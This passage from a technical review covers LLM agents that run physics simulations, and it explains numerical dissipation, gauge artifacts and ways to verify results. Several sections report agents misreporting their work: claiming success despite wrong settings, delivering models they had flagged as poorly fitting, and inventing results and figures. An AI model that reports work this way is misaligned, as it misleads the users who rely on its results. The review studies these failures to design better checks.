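*EasyFoam* (2026) introduces a benchmark that separately scores whether the run finished, whether it is numerically sound, and whether it delivers the quantity the user asked for. Other studies have found large gaps between how often runs finish and how often they deliver what was asked for. ChatCFD, an OpenFOAM agent, completed 82.1% of its test cases but set up the physics faithfully in only 68.1%, according to figures collected in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (2026). *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) cites a study of agents operating COMSOL, a commercial simulator, in which the agents' commands ran 88% of the time but rarely produced the correct value.

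Most of ChatCFD's test cases were OpenFOAM tutorials or variations on them. Fan and colleagues used two harder cases from the research literature, flow past a wing section and flow through a nozzle. They made 13 versions of these with different solvers, turbulence models and conditions. They rebuilt ChatCFD with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash and compared it with their own agent, PhyNiKCE, on the same models. PhyNiKCE looks up compatible settings by fixed rules, whereas many earlier agents search for text with similar wording. In 100 runs each, the rebuilt ChatCFD executed 42 and got 26 right, while PhyNiKCE executed 81 and got 51 right. A run counted as executed if the solver got through just ten steps without crashing.

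Of PhyNiKCE's 49 failures, 32 broke down or became unphysical later in the run, and seven used up their 30 rounds of repairs. The other ten ran to the end and gave a sound solution to the wrong problem. One of them had the wing at 0 degrees instead of 10. That wing section is symmetrical, so it produces no lift at 0 degrees, and checking the lift would have exposed the mistake. But PhyNiKCE checks only that the settings are consistent with each other and never compares the finished flow with the request.

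*CFD Forge* (Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes an agent, running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, that sets up a simulation, interprets the output and proposes what to do next. A fixed program, rather than the language model, then measures quantities such as the balance between inflow and outflow, and accepts or rejects the run.

One of their examples, run without the agent, is the turbulent flow around a cube. The flow was still developing when the run ended, but most people would have called it settled, because the solver finished without trouble and the average drag drifted by less than 0.1% over the final stretch. The sideways force was still oscillating, and its average size in the second half of that stretch was 2.1 times its size in the first. The check, which Oza and colleagues added afterwards, therefore rejected the run. They then showed the same record to the language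 model three times. Twice it correctly concluded that the flow was still developing, and once it mistook the growth for a numerical instability.

Oza and colleagues tested what the fixed checks contribute by taking the record of a good run and planting one fault at a time, such as an entry stating that the solver had not completed. Thirteen of these faults were visible in the data the model received. Without the check results, the model accepted 12 of the 13 faulty records every time they asked, usually because the simulation had reached its target time. With the check results, it accepted none. However, a simple rule with no language model reached the same verdicts, so the model added nothing to this decision. The two tests also used different instructions, and a stronger model might do better without the checks.

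Fixed checks can contain mistakes too. An early version of CFD Forge rejected a healthy run because it mistook a routine start-up message for a fatal error.

Newer models get further before they fail. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) tested agents on scientific software, including OpenFOAM tasks that require runs on two meshes. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 failed a combined eight times, always after the solver was running on both meshes. Weaker models often didn't get that far, and on some tasks Kimi K3 spent most of its 100 steps reading the installation files. Across all the models, 31 failures ended when the agent declared that it was done or gave up, typically with 66 steps left. In 18 of these, the agent reported success without noticing a wrong setting or a loss of precision in the exported results. Some mistakes could be corrected by changing one word or line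 in the agent's simulation case.

### Quantum simulations, with and without documentation

An exact description of 64 interacting quantum spins takes 2⁶⁴ numbers, far too many to store. Tensor networks compress the description by limiting how much entanglement, or quantum correlation, it can hold. A parameter called the bond dimension, M, sets this limit. Computing time grows roughly as M³, so doubling M makes the calculation take about eight times as long.

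In *Autonomous Quantum Simulation through Large Language Model Agents*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) had agents use a tensor-network package called Renormalizer for three tasks: a magnetic phase transition, a two-level system in contact with its surroundings, and the light-triggered change in the retinal molecule's shape that begins vision. They compared three arrangements. In the first, one agent had to work out how to use the package from its source code. In the second, the agent also received about 43,000 tokens of tutorials, examples and selected code. In the third, a "conductor" and seven specialist agents shared the work and had the same documentation.

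Each arrangement attempted each task five times, and each run was scored out of 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.87 when it worked alone without documentation, often losing points because it reported results and figures that didn't exist. With documentation and a team, it averaged 8.13. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best. Its team averaged 9.47 and got a perfect score in 87% of runs. Claude Opus 4.5 lost points mostly because it sent empty commands instead of program files, mainly on the retinal task, an error that has little to do with its understanding of physics.

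Li and colleagues conclude that documentation and teamwork are both essential. Their results support the value of documentation, and the team did better than the single agent with documentation. But they didn't test a team without documentation, so the benefit of teamwork alone is unknown.

*Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from manuals in 100 tasks based on published papers. Without manuals, agents usually got fewer than half their scripts to run, even after eight attempts. With them, the share sometimes reached about three quarters. Manuals didn't prevent errors in the physics, though, and in one task Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a script that ran but had the wrong number of particles. Both studies used models from 2025.

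In the best runs by Li and colleagues, the agents handled numerical parameters much as a careful physicist would. For the two-level system, DeepSeek's team compared bond dimensions of 8, 12 and 16 and described the surroundings with 100 to 400 vibrations. It started the 54 main simulations only after the results had settled. In a failed run of the same task, a single agent without documentation left the bond dimension at 1, which allows no entanglement. Its output looked complete, but nearly every point in the final diagram was an error.

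Reasoning mattered more here than in SimulCost. In early trials with DeepSeek's reasoning switched off, the reviewing agent kept rejecting correct results for the magnet on the grounds that the energy should rise with the applied field, when it should fall. The mistake disappeared when Li and colleagues switched reasoning on.

### Which parameters an agent may tune

An agent may adjust numerical parameters until the result stops changing, but it must not adjust physical parameters until the result looks right.

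Consider water flowing past a cylinder. Its behaviour depends on the Reynolds number,

Re = UL/ν

where U is the speed of the flow, L the cylinder's diameter and ν the viscosity. At Re = 100, vortices peel off alternately from the two sides. Suppose the agent's simulation keeps blowing up because the mesh is too coarse. Raising the viscosity tenfold may well cure the problem, since viscosity damps disturbances. The run then finishes with a smooth, steady wake, but Re is now 10, and at that value there are no vortices to shed. The simulation now describes a thicker liquid, and as with the faulty rod program, refining the mesh won't expose the mistake.

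PhyNiKCE's instructions guard against such edits by repeating the problem's physical properties and boundary conditions at every repair and requiring any new value to agree with them. Repairs can also break working parts of a setup, which *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) lists among the recurring failures of language models in simulation. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes how an unchecked setting or geometric assumption from an early stage passes into later ones because nothing prompts anyone to look at it again.

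Tuning numerical parameters towards an expected answer can also produce misleading results. In one CFD Forge case, gas flowed through a nozzle for which a simplified theory predicts the exit conditions. After 1 millisecond of simulated time, the exit values were within 0.7% of the theory, but the flow hadn't settled, with inflow and outflow still differing by 1.35%. In a run of the same case to 6 milliseconds, the flow had settled and the exit pressure differed from the theory by 1.8%. An agent told to match the theory would have stopped too early and reported the closer match. CFD Forge hides the theoretical values from the model and uses a program to make the comparison afterwards.

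The choice of turbulence model is a harder case because it is an assumption about the physics, and refining the mesh does not remove its effect. Fan and colleagues found that even when the agent sets up one common model, k–ε, correctly, its results depart from the measured pressures on the wing at 15 degrees, which is a known weakness of the model. If an agent tries three turbulence models and reports only the one closest to the measurements, it has fitted its simulation to the data, and the agreement is weak evidence that the simulation will work at another angle.

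When a physical parameter is unknown and has to come from measurements, the proper procedure is to fit it to some experiments and test the result on another. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) describes agents doing this with Modelica, a language for modelling physical systems. In one set of tasks with artificial data, 47 models had the required form but failed the test of their behaviour, and 41 of these fitted even the data used to tune them too poorly. In 37 of 39 cases examined more closely, the error the agent itself had calculated was over the limit. In 23 of those, the agent delivered the model even though its report mentioned the poor fit or a flaw in the model.

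## Energy loss and smoothing caused by the numerical method

If an agent raises the viscosity to keep a run going, the change appears in the input file. The discretisation can also add viscosity, called numerical dissipation, which has much the same effect on the flow but doesn't appear in any file. It shrinks waves, slows vortices and blurs sharp edges, all of which also happen in nature.

### Where the extra diffusion comes from

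The advection equation,

∂u/∂t + a ∂u/∂x = 0

describes a pattern u, such as a patch of dye in a stream, that moves to the right at constant speed a without changing shape. The first-order upwind scheme estimates the slope at each grid point from the point itself and its upstream neighbour:

new uᵢ = uᵢ − C (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), with C = aΔt/Δx

Here C is again the Courant number. To find out which equation this recipe really solves, we can replace the two other values by Taylor expansions around point i and the present time:

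uᵢ₋₁ ≈ u − Δx ∂u/∂x + (Δx²/2) ∂²u/∂x²

new uᵢ ≈ u + Δt ∂u/∂t + (Δt²/2) ∂²u/∂t²

Inserting both and dividing by Δt gives

∂u/∂t + a ∂u/∂x = (aΔx/2) ∂²u/∂x² − (Δt/2) ∂²u/∂t²

For a pattern moving at speed a, the second time derivative is approximately a² times the second space derivative. The right-hand side therefore becomes D ∂²u/∂x², with

D = (aΔx/2)(1 − C)

This is the term that spreads heat along the graphite rod, so the program is very nearly solving an equation in which the dye diffuses as it drifts.

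With a = 1, Δx = 0.01 and C = 0.5, D is 0.0025. Diffusion multiplies the amplitude of a wave of length λ by exp(−4π²Dt/λ²), so a wave of length 0.25 keeps about 21% of its amplitude after one unit of time, although the true equation preserves all of it. Halving the spacing at the same C raises this to about 45%. Keeping 99% would take a grid about 157 times finer than the original and, because the time step shrinks too, about 25,000 times as much computation.

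Shortening the time step alone makes the smoothing worse, because C falls and 1 − C rises. With a tenth of the original time step, the wave keeps only 5%. Even shorter steps lower this only to about 4%, so an agent that tested only the time step would wrongly conclude that the answer had converged.

The diffusion also keeps the scheme stable. Estimating the slope from the neighbours on both sides is more accurate and removes the term aΔx/2, but it leaves D = −a²Δt/2, which is negative, so small ripples grow until the computation fails. Better schemes largely avoid this trade-off between accuracy and stability, but the most robust option a solver offers is often one of the most dissipative.

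### Energy drift in an oscillator

Time-stepping can create energy as well as destroy it. A mass on a frictionless spring obeys x′ = v and v′ = −ω²x, where ω sets the frequency, and its energy is proportional to E = v² + ω²x². Explicit Euler gives

new x = x + Δt v

new v = v − ω²Δt x

When we square these and add them up, the cross terms cancel:

new E = (1 + ω²Δt²) E

At ωΔt = 0.01, one oscillation takes about 630 steps, which most people would consider fine resolution. With explicit Euler, the energy grows by only 0.01% per step, but after 10,000 steps, or 16 oscillations, it has grown 2.7 times. Implicit Euler divides the energy by the same factor at each step, so after 10,000 steps 37% is left, and a plot of the run looks like the motion of a spring with friction.

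A small change to the explicit program avoids both errors. If the program calculates the new v first and then uses that value to update x, the energy wobbles by up to about 1% but doesn't drift. This method is called symplectic Euler.

### Artificial viscosity, limiters and filters

Programmers sometimes add dissipation on purpose, most often for shocks. A real shock in a gas is usually far thinner than a grid cell, and it turns some of the gas's kinetic energy into heat. Artificial viscosity spreads the shock over a few cells and supplies this heating. The conservation laws determine how much heating a shock must produce, so the exact strength of the added viscosity should matter little. *A discontinuous Galerkin method with artificial viscosity geared toward numerical relativity applications* (2026) gives the usual conditions that the viscosity should be zero away from shocks and, even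 at a shock, too weak to affect the physics much.

A limiter flattens the slopes that a scheme uses near a jump so that the solution doesn't overshoot. *Shaderous* (Guillochon, 2026) explains that a limiter that uses only three cells can't distinguish a smooth peak from a jump, so it flattens both. Guillochon's gas-dynamics code, which AI agents can operate, applies its limiter only where a quantity changes by more than 1% of its natural scale across a cell. This restriction reduced the largest error in a test with a smooth moving peak by a factor of 2.5 to 5, but increased errors in shock tests by a few percent.

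Filters remove the shortest waves after each time step, which is useful against ripples too short for the grid to represent. But a filter that also removes 0.1% of a wave of interest at each step leaves 37% of it after 1,000 steps. Halving the time step doubles the number of times the filter is applied over the same simulated time, which leaves 14%.

Dissipation can also enter through the formula for the flow between neighbouring cells. Guillochon tested two such formulas on a slowly spinning vortex in a gas without viscosity, where it should spin forever. With the standard formula on a grid of 64 × 64 cells, the vortex lost 15% of its kinetic energy in two units of time. Someone who saw only this run could easily have attributed the loss to friction in the gas. With a formula designed for slow flows, the vortex lost 6% on the same grid over the same time. When Guillochon reduced the damping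 much further, the vortex gained energy without limit.

Extra viscosity can also stop a simulation from crashing without making its details reliable. *Entropy correction artificial viscosity for high order DG methods* (2026) simulates two streams that slide past each other and roll up into vortices. Such simulations can crash when the density or pressure becomes negative, and the added viscosity prevents this. But the solution depends strongly on the discretisation and may never converge as the grid gets finer, so the paper presents the simulation mainly as a test of robustness.

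### False heating around black holes

Astrophysicists have struggled with a false effect of this kind for decades. When a star comes too close to a massive black hole, tides tear it apart, and some of the debris later falls back in a thin stream. Simulations since the 1990s have shown the stream heating up and fanning out as it swings past the black hole. In one simulation, up to 75% of the gas that had been bound to the black hole escaped. *On the origin of anomalous dissipation in simulations of tidal disruption events* (Nixon, Coughlin and Andalman, 2026) traces the effect to numerical dissipation.

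Their simulations represent the gas as moving particles. Artificial viscosity adds a pressure between two particles only if they are approaching each other:

extra pressure = −½ αρ (c + β|w|) w if w < 0, otherwise 0

Here w is the relative velocity along the line between the particles (negative when they approach), ρ is the density, c is the speed of sound, and α and β set the strength of the extra pressure. As the stream falls in, it stretches and the particles separate, so the extra pressure is zero. Past the closest point, the gas in front slows down and the gas behind catches up. Real gas would compress smoothly, without a shock. But the stream moves more than a thousand times faster than sound, so neighbouring particles in a coarse simulation have very different velocities, and the artificial viscosity acts as it would in a shock.

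With a million particles and no artificial viscosity, the stream stayed narrow. When the calculation left out heating from the viscosity, a β of 0.002 was enough to broaden the stream noticeably, and the standard value of 2 produced the fan. But switching off the viscosity doesn't solve the problem, because the outgoing stream then passed straight through the incoming one, whereas real streams would collide. Another group found that the fan almost disappeared with ten billion particles, but even then the total dissipation had not converged.

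By varying β and the number of particles, Nixon and colleagues could make the debris form a disc quickly, fall almost directly into the black hole, or spread out in a hot cloud. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had envisaged the first two outcomes in 1988. None of the three persisted when the resolution changed. An agent looking for evidence of any one of them could have found settings that seemed to provide it.

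### Numerical dissipation in turbulence

In turbulence, large eddies break up into smaller ones, and viscosity turns the motion of the smallest into heat. If the grid is too coarse for the smallest eddies, numerical dissipation removes the energy instead. Physicists sometimes rely on this deliberately, an approach called implicit large-eddy simulation. This is reasonable as long as they draw conclusions only about eddies much larger than a grid cell.

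The Taylor expansion used above becomes impractical for flows this complicated. In *Characterization of Numerical Dissipation in Simulations of Magnetohydrodynamic Turbulence*, Hua, Zhao and Qiao (2026) therefore measured the dissipation from the simulation's output. They inserted the results of several consecutive time steps into the original equations and calculated the derivatives with a much more accurate scheme. An exact solution would satisfy the equations, so any remainder came from the simulation's own scheme.

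In simulations of a magnetised fluid on a grid of 256 × 256 × 256 cells, numerical dissipation dominated when the physical viscosity was 10⁻⁵ in the simulation's units. At 6.5 × 10⁻⁵, physical viscosity removed more energy than numerical dissipation did. At 2 × 10⁻⁴, it wiped out the range of medium-sized eddies in which energy should pass to smaller eddies without loss. The useful range of viscosities therefore spanned less than a factor of 20.

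The numerical loss also didn't behave like an ordinary viscosity. Whatever the physical viscosity, the loss was strongest for waves about 6 or 12 cells long, depending on the scheme. It differed between directions, and under some conditions the numerical method added energy instead of removing it. Hua and colleagues conclude that no single "effective viscosity" can describe this behavior, although other researchers often quote one.

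Theory predicts that the energy of medium-sized eddies falls off as k^(−5/3), where k is the number of waves that fit into a given length. In four runs without physical viscosity, the one with the coarser grid and the more dissipative scheme came closest to this scaling, so an agent that used the scaling to choose the best run would have picked the most dissipative one. Using either a finer grid or a less dissipative scheme roughly halved the peak numerical dissipation, but energy then piled up at scales slightly larger than those where the dissipation acts.

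### Why an agent may favour dissipative settings

There are few documented cases of agents or language models choosing too much dissipation. The closest are the over-filtered shock in the comparison by Toscano and colleagues and the first-order transport programs in the test by Linghu and Wang. Neither result shows why the models made these choices, and nobody seems to have tested whether agents pick dissipative settings to finish a run. They might, but this is an inference from how people instruct and evaluate them.

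In their OpenFOAM instructions, Xiao and colleagues tell the agent to keep fixing errors until the run reaches its end time. For steady flows, they recommend "bounded schemes first", meaning schemes that prevent overshoots, often by adding dissipation near steep changes. The final validation step is to confirm that the run reached the end time and to list its output. This is sensible advice for getting a case to run, but it gives the agent no reason to switch to a less dissipative scheme afterwards.

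Other instructions protect the physical parameters but let the agent change the numerical ones. The repair prompts in *Foam-Agent 2.0* (2025) and *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) forbid the agent to change anything the user specified. A user who asks for water at a certain speed has probably specified the viscosity but not the limiter or the advection scheme. When a run is unstable, the agent by Fan and colleagues looks up settings that will stabilise it, such as a different scheme for transporting velocity. The agent in *AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) can reuse schemes from similar successful cases when it repeats a rejected run. It could therefore spread a dissipative scheme from one case to others.

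An agent can end up using dissipative schemes without preferring them. Suppose it picks schemes at random and repairs only the runs that crash. Schemes that add energy tend to crash, so the agent replaces them, while schemes that remove too much energy finish and stay in use. The error corrector in *PhysCodeBench* (2026) likewise acts only when a run fails. In other cases, the designers choose the dissipation themselves. The simulator in *PhysAgent* (2026) has built-in damping, which loses some angular momentum in exchange for stability in violent collisions.

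Other errors may be more common. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* found violations in 180 of 348 runnable simulations written by language models, mostly wrong coefficients or boundary conditions. The paper's categories don't include smoothing by the numerical scheme, so this isn't evidence that such smoothing is rare.

Agents can also design schemes with good energy behaviour when that is the task. *GradAgent* (2026) describes a system that derived six schemes for the motion of vesicles, small fluid-filled sacs, and proved that they conserve the right quantities and that a discrete version of the energy never increases. Such a proof rules out a blow-up but not excessive damping. For example, implicit Euler never increases the energy of the frictionless spring, but it loses 63% of it. In numerical tests, the errors of the vesicle schemes also shrank at the expected rates.

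### Checking the energy budget

The most direct check is to account for all the energy:

numerical loss = energy supplied − energy carried out − physical dissipation − increase in stored energy

Suppose a stirrer supplies 10 W to water in a closed box, and the water's kinetic energy has stopped changing. If the viscous heating calculated from the velocities is 4 W, the scheme is removing the other 6 W. If the heating came to more than 10 W, the scheme would be adding energy, as explicit Euler does.

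For a gas, the energy budget has to track kinetic energy and heat separately, because an agent that checks only the total can miss a loss of kinetic energy. Guillochon's code conserves total energy to within rounding error, but its vortex still slowed down as kinetic energy turned into heat.

A balanced energy budget also doesn't guarantee that the simulated behavior is correct. A heavily damped simulation could pass through the same loophole as the nearly motionless wind turbine in the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues. The check therefore needs a second condition, such as the speed the rotor should reach.

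The same accounting works for matter. In *False Summit and Silent Drift*, agents simulated the growth of graphene from methane, and up to 73% of the methane disappeared before any reaction could account for it. The loss looked just like consumption at the surface. It was caused by a transport equation that neglected changes in gas density, not by numerical dissipation, but a similar check applies. With the reaction switched off, the amount of methane should not decrease.

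Looking at pictures of the flow is a weaker check. In the agent by Somasekharan and colleagues, a vision model inspects each result. It caught 14 of 16 planted faults, such as missing output or values of the wrong size. None of the 16 was excessive smoothing, which is harder to see because a smoothed flow still looks plausible.

### Changing the scheme and comparing viscosities

Physical decay should stay the same when the scheme changes. An agent can repeat the run on the same grid with a less dissipative scheme or a weaker limiter, as in Guillochon's vortex test, where the loss fell from 15% to 6%. If the new setup crashes, the agent should report that instead of quietly going back to the first one. The agent can also set the physical viscosity to zero. In the upwind example, it is already zero and the wave still shrinks to 21%, so the scheme must be responsible.

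Comparing with a slightly finer grid is less informative. The agent by Somasekharan and colleagues compares its mesh with one about 5% finer in most places and 10% finer near walls, and looks more closely if a result changes by more than 5%. In the upwind example, a wave of length 0.5 keeps 67% of its amplitude on the original grid and 69% with 5% smaller spacing. The two results differ by only 2%, so they would pass this check even though the wave has lost about a third of its amplitude.

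The numerical viscosity can also be estimated and compared with the physical one. For the wave of length 0.25, the measured decay to 21% gives

D = ln(1/0.21) × 0.25²/(4π²) ≈ 0.0025

If the fluid has a physical viscosity of 0.001 in the same units, the wave should keep 53% of its amplitude. Numerical viscosity raises the total to 0.0035, so the wave keeps 11%. The simulation then describes a fluid 3.5 times as viscous as the one specified in the input file.

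When artificial viscosity is an explicit term in the program, its heating provides a similar estimate. *Global Disc Simulations of the Magnetorotational Instability using Smoothed Particle Magnetohydrodynamics* (2026) divides the heating rate by the square of the local velocity gradients. If parallel layers of fluid slide past each other, this reduces to

numerical viscosity = heating per kilogram / (shear rate)²

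For example, a heating rate of 0.004 W/kg at a shear rate of 2 per second corresponds to a viscosity of 0.001 m²/s. The estimate doesn't include dissipation from other parts of the method, so it may be too low.

Some simulations of gas discs use artificial viscosity to represent physical viscosity. *Minimising the numerical viscosity in Smoothed Particle Hydrodynamics simulations of discs* (2025) advises against this, partly because a widely used program reports a lower viscosity than the one acting on the gas. The paper recommends adding physical viscosity as a separate term and keeping numerical viscosity as small as possible.

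The separate viscosity term can also be wrong. *A More Rigorous Test Problem For Viscous Hydrodynamics Codes* (2026) tested three codes on a flow whose exact decay is known. All three converged properly when the density was uniform, but a 2016 version of the code Disco failed when the density varied, because its viscosity formula was correct only for uniform density.

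## Effects that come from the choice of coordinates

Excess numerical viscosity changes how the simulated fluid behaves, and a finer grid reduces this error. Coordinate artifacts come from the coordinates used to describe the system, so even a solution with no numerical error can contain them. They matter most in general relativity, which lets physicists label points in space and moments in time almost however they like.

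Sperhake (2026), in *The Era of Precision in Computational Models of Gravitational Waves*, compares the freedom to choose coordinates to measuring longitude from a stadium in Mexico City instead of Greenwich. Every place on Earth gets a new longitude, but nothing on the ground changes. Physicists call such a choice of description a gauge. Experts can find it hard to tell the effects of a gauge from physical effects. For about forty years after Einstein first derived gravitational waves, he and others wavered over whether the waves were real or a mathematical artifact.

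In general relativity, the metric is a set of functions that converts small differences in coordinates into distances and times. It has ten independent components. As Shukla, Radice and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping of Spacetimes with Neural Networks*, Einstein's equations determine these components only up to four arbitrary functions, one for each coordinate. A simulation's output therefore reflects both the physics and the choice of coordinates.

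### The edge of a black hole

For a black hole of mass M that doesn't spin, the metric in Schwarzschild's coordinates is

ds² = −(1 − 2M/r) dt² + dr²/(1 − 2M/r) + r² dΩ²

where ds is the separation between two nearby events and dΩ is a small angle. The units make mass a length, so that r = 2M is about 3 km for an object as heavy as the Sun. At this radius, the horizon, the factor in front of dr² becomes infinite.

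To find out whether anything physical becomes infinite there, we can calculate a curvature scalar, a number that has the same value at a given event in every coordinate system. The usual choice for this black hole is

48M²/r⁶

At r = 2M it equals 48M²/(64M⁶) = 0.75/M⁴, which is finite. At r = 0 it is infinite, so the singularity at the centre is real. A different time coordinate, v = t + r + 2M ln(r/2M − 1), removes the trouble at the horizon:

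ds² = −(1 − 2M/r) dv² + 2 dv dr + r² dΩ²

No component of this metric diverges at r = 2M, although it describes the same black hole.

The coordinate t can also mislead without producing an infinite number in the output, and the error is then easier to miss. An object that falls from rest far away takes 9.3M on its own clock to get from r = 8M to the horizon, but t goes to infinity over the same part of the fall. A plot of the object's position against t therefore shows it slowing down and stopping just outside the black hole. An agent that interpreted the plot literally would wrongly report that falling matter piles up at the horizon.

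### A wave in flat spacetime

The second example is a standard test for relativity codes, the gauge wave. Babiuc, Szilágyi and Winicour, in *Testing numerical evolution with the shifted gauge wave*, give its metric as

ds² = (1 − H)(−dt² + dx²) + dy² + dz², with H = A sin(2π(x − t)/d)

Here A is the amplitude and d the wavelength. *Towards a gauge-polyvalent Numerical Relativity code* (2008) points out that one could naively read this as a wave travelling at the speed of light. With A = 0.5, the distance between two grid points whose coordinates differ by 0.02 varies between 0.014 and 0.024 as the wave passes.

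But the spacetime is flat. To see this, let u = x − t and w = x + t, so that −dt² + dx² = du dw. Since H depends only on u, we can define a new coordinate

U = u + (Ad/2π) cos(2πu/d)

for which dU = (1 − H) du. The metric is then dU dw + dy² + dz². With X = (w + U)/2 and T = (w − U)/2, this becomes

ds² = −dT² + dX² + dy² + dz²

which is empty space without gravity. Only the grid points are oscillating. Two particles floating freely at rest in this space stay the same distance apart, whereas a real gravitational wave would change the distance between particles lying across its path.

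The name "extrinsic curvature" can be misleading, because the quantity can be nonzero even in flat spacetime. It describes how a slice of constant time bends within spacetime, and a slice can bend in flat spacetime just as a sheet of paper can bend in a room. *Numerical experiments of adjusted BSSN systems for controlling constraint violations* (2007) gives the gauge wave's extrinsic curvature, which reaches about πA/d, or 0.03 for A = 0.01 and d = 1.

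The test is harder than it looks. *Toward standard testbeds for numerical relativity* chose amplitudes of 0.01 and 0.1, because larger ones can quickly produce coordinate singularities. According to *Implementation of standard testbeds for numerical relativity* (2007), most codes still found it challenging. One reason is that the gauge wave has close relatives that grow:

ds² = e^(λt) (1 − H)(−dt² + dx²) + dy² + dz²

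This metric is also flat for every value of λ. If numerical error starts such a mode with λ = 0.1, its exponential factor reaches 148 by t = 50. The output then seems to show a wave that gains energy without a source.

### How coordinate effects enter simulations

Relativity codes usually build spacetime one slice at a time. The lapse α sets how much time passes on local clocks between one slice and the next, and the shift moves the grid points sideways. Shukla and colleagues describe a popular rule for the lapse, called 1+log slicing, which without the shift is

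∂α/∂t = −2αK

where K is the trace of the extrinsic curvature. Near a forming singularity, this rule drives α towards zero, so the slices never reach it. Where α is 0.01, a local clock advances by one unit while the simulation's time advances by 100. In a film of the simulation, a collapsing star therefore seems to stop collapsing.

Because time advances outside the black hole but almost stops inside, the slices stretch between the two regions and the distance between neighbouring grid points grows. This grid stretching lowers the resolution where the geometry changes fastest, so codes adjust the shift to control it. An object's coordinate size can also change when the object itself does not. In the coordinates that many simulations start from, the horizon of a black hole at rest is at r = M/2 instead of the Schwarzschild value of 2M, but its area is 16πM² in both cases.

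In those starting coordinates, the metric of space is the flat one multiplied by ψ⁴, with

ψ = 1 + M/(2r)

This function is infinite at r = 0, a point called the puncture. The puncture represents a second, infinitely distant region of space on the far side of a wormhole, though it is easy to mistake for the singularity. At r = 0.01M, the curvature scalar is nearly five million times smaller than at the horizon, and it falls to zero at the puncture.

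Spherical coordinates cause a different problem at the poles, where all the lines of longitude meet. Many equations contain a factor of 1/sin²θ, where θ is the angle from the axis, and this factor is infinite on the axis even when the physical solution is smooth. Grid points half a degree from the pole are also 115 times closer together in the east–west direction than at the equator, so an explicit solver needs correspondingly shorter time steps. A narrow jet along the axis may be real, or it may come from how the program treats points near the axis. Tilting the simulated object relative to the grid can help distinguish the two, because a real jet should tilt with the object.

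#### Waves at a finite distance

Gravitational waves have a clean definition only infinitely far from their source, but most grids end at a finite distance. In simulations of colliding black holes, Qiao and Liu (2026), in *Collisions of Multiple Black Holes*, read off the waves at r = 80M. At such a distance, the signal still contains parts that depend on the radius and on the coordinates there. Arrival times need a correction too, because waves leaving a black hole follow

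r* = r + 2M ln(r/2M − 1)

instead of r. Between 80M and 160M, this adds about 1.4M to the travel time. An agent that ignored the correction would find that the same wave arrived late at the outer radius, and refining the grid wouldn't help.

The usual remedies are to extrapolate from several radii or to pass the data to a second program that follows the waves outwards. *The shape of nonlinearity in binary-black-hole dynamics* (Islam, 2026) instead uses coordinates that compress the outer region so that infinity lies on the grid.

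#### False ripples in the early universe

Cosmologists encounter gauge effects when they study small variations in the density of the universe. In a uniform universe filled with matter, the density falls as the universe expands. If the slices of constant time run slightly late in some places, the density there appears lower. A delay of T produces a false fractional variation in density of three times the expansion rate multiplied by T. For a delay of a thousandth of the expansion time (one divided by the expansion rate), that is 0.3%.

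In such a universe the expansion rate is 2/(3t), so a constant delay T gives a false density variation of 2T/t. One kind of real density variation also fades as 1/t, so the rate of decay is not enough to tell them apart. Comparing densities at equal readings of clocks that travel with the matter removes the false variation.

Claude confused gauge conventions, which are choices of coordinates, in the Boltzmann solver, although Mishra-Sharma gives no details of the errors. An obvious risk in such a program is using the density from one gauge in an equation written for another.

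### Checks and what they miss

Curvature scalars are enough to answer the question about the horizon, but they can't show that a spacetime is flat. A real plane gravitational wave in empty space curves spacetime, yet all its curvature scalars are zero. To show that the gauge wave is flat, a program therefore has to calculate every component of the curvature tensor. If all the components are zero in one coordinate system, they are zero in all coordinate systems.

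Curvature also requires second derivatives, which amplify numerical noise. On a grid with a spacing of 0.01, noise of 10⁻⁸ that alternates between neighbouring points becomes an error of 4 × 10⁻⁴ in the second derivative. A scalar has a definite value at each event, but a graph of it against r still depends on how r is defined.

Gauge-invariant quantities such as a horizon's area avoid that last problem, but they don't show that the simulation began with the right system. If a black hole has the wrong mass, its horizon area will be gauge-invariant but still wrong. Some quantities are invariant only for small disturbances, so a check based on them becomes unreliable as the disturbance grows.

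#### Monitoring the constraints

Four of Einstein's ten equations don't describe change from one slice to the next. They are constraints that every slice must satisfy. Qiao and Liu write the first, called the Hamiltonian constraint, as

R − KᵢⱼKⁱʲ + K² − 16πρ = 0

where R is the scalar curvature of the slice, Kᵢⱼ its extrinsic curvature and ρ the density of matter. The other three, the momentum constraints, concern the flow of energy. In a simulation the left-hand side is never exactly zero, but it should shrink at the expected rate as the grid gets finer, as in any convergence test. If it settles at a nonzero value instead, the program isn't solving Einstein's equations.

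This check can't detect the growing gauge wave, which satisfies every constraint exactly. Babiuc and colleagues found a more troublesome example when they tested a version of the wave with a nonzero shift. Their code, like many others, solved a rearranged form of Einstein's equations that is equivalent to the original only if the coordinates satisfy an extra condition. The rearranged equations have the solution

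ds² = −dt² + dx² + dy² + dz² + (e^(λt) − 1)(dx − dt)²

The Hamiltonian and momentum constraints are exactly zero for this metric. But two other components of Einstein's equations, which should also be zero in empty space, equal −½λ²e^(λt). The spacetime is therefore physically wrong, and the error grows exponentially. Monitoring the extra coordinate condition reveals the error, as does computing the four-dimensional scalar curvature, which should be zero but equals λ²e^(λt).

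Two errors can also hide each other. *Towards a gauge-polyvalent Numerical Relativity code* describes gauge-wave results in which, at the finest resolution, a growing mode just compensated for the numerical dissipation, so the wave kept its height despite both errors.

#### Repeating the run in another gauge

A second run with different rules for the lapse and shift should give the same physics. The growing gauge wave would probably fail this test, since it grows only in one particular set of coordinates. But the two runs can't be compared point by point, because the same coordinates may refer to different events in each, so physicists usually compare the waves far from the source. Shukla and colleagues point out that even waves at infinity can be described in more than one way, and that this choice has to be fixed before they are compared.

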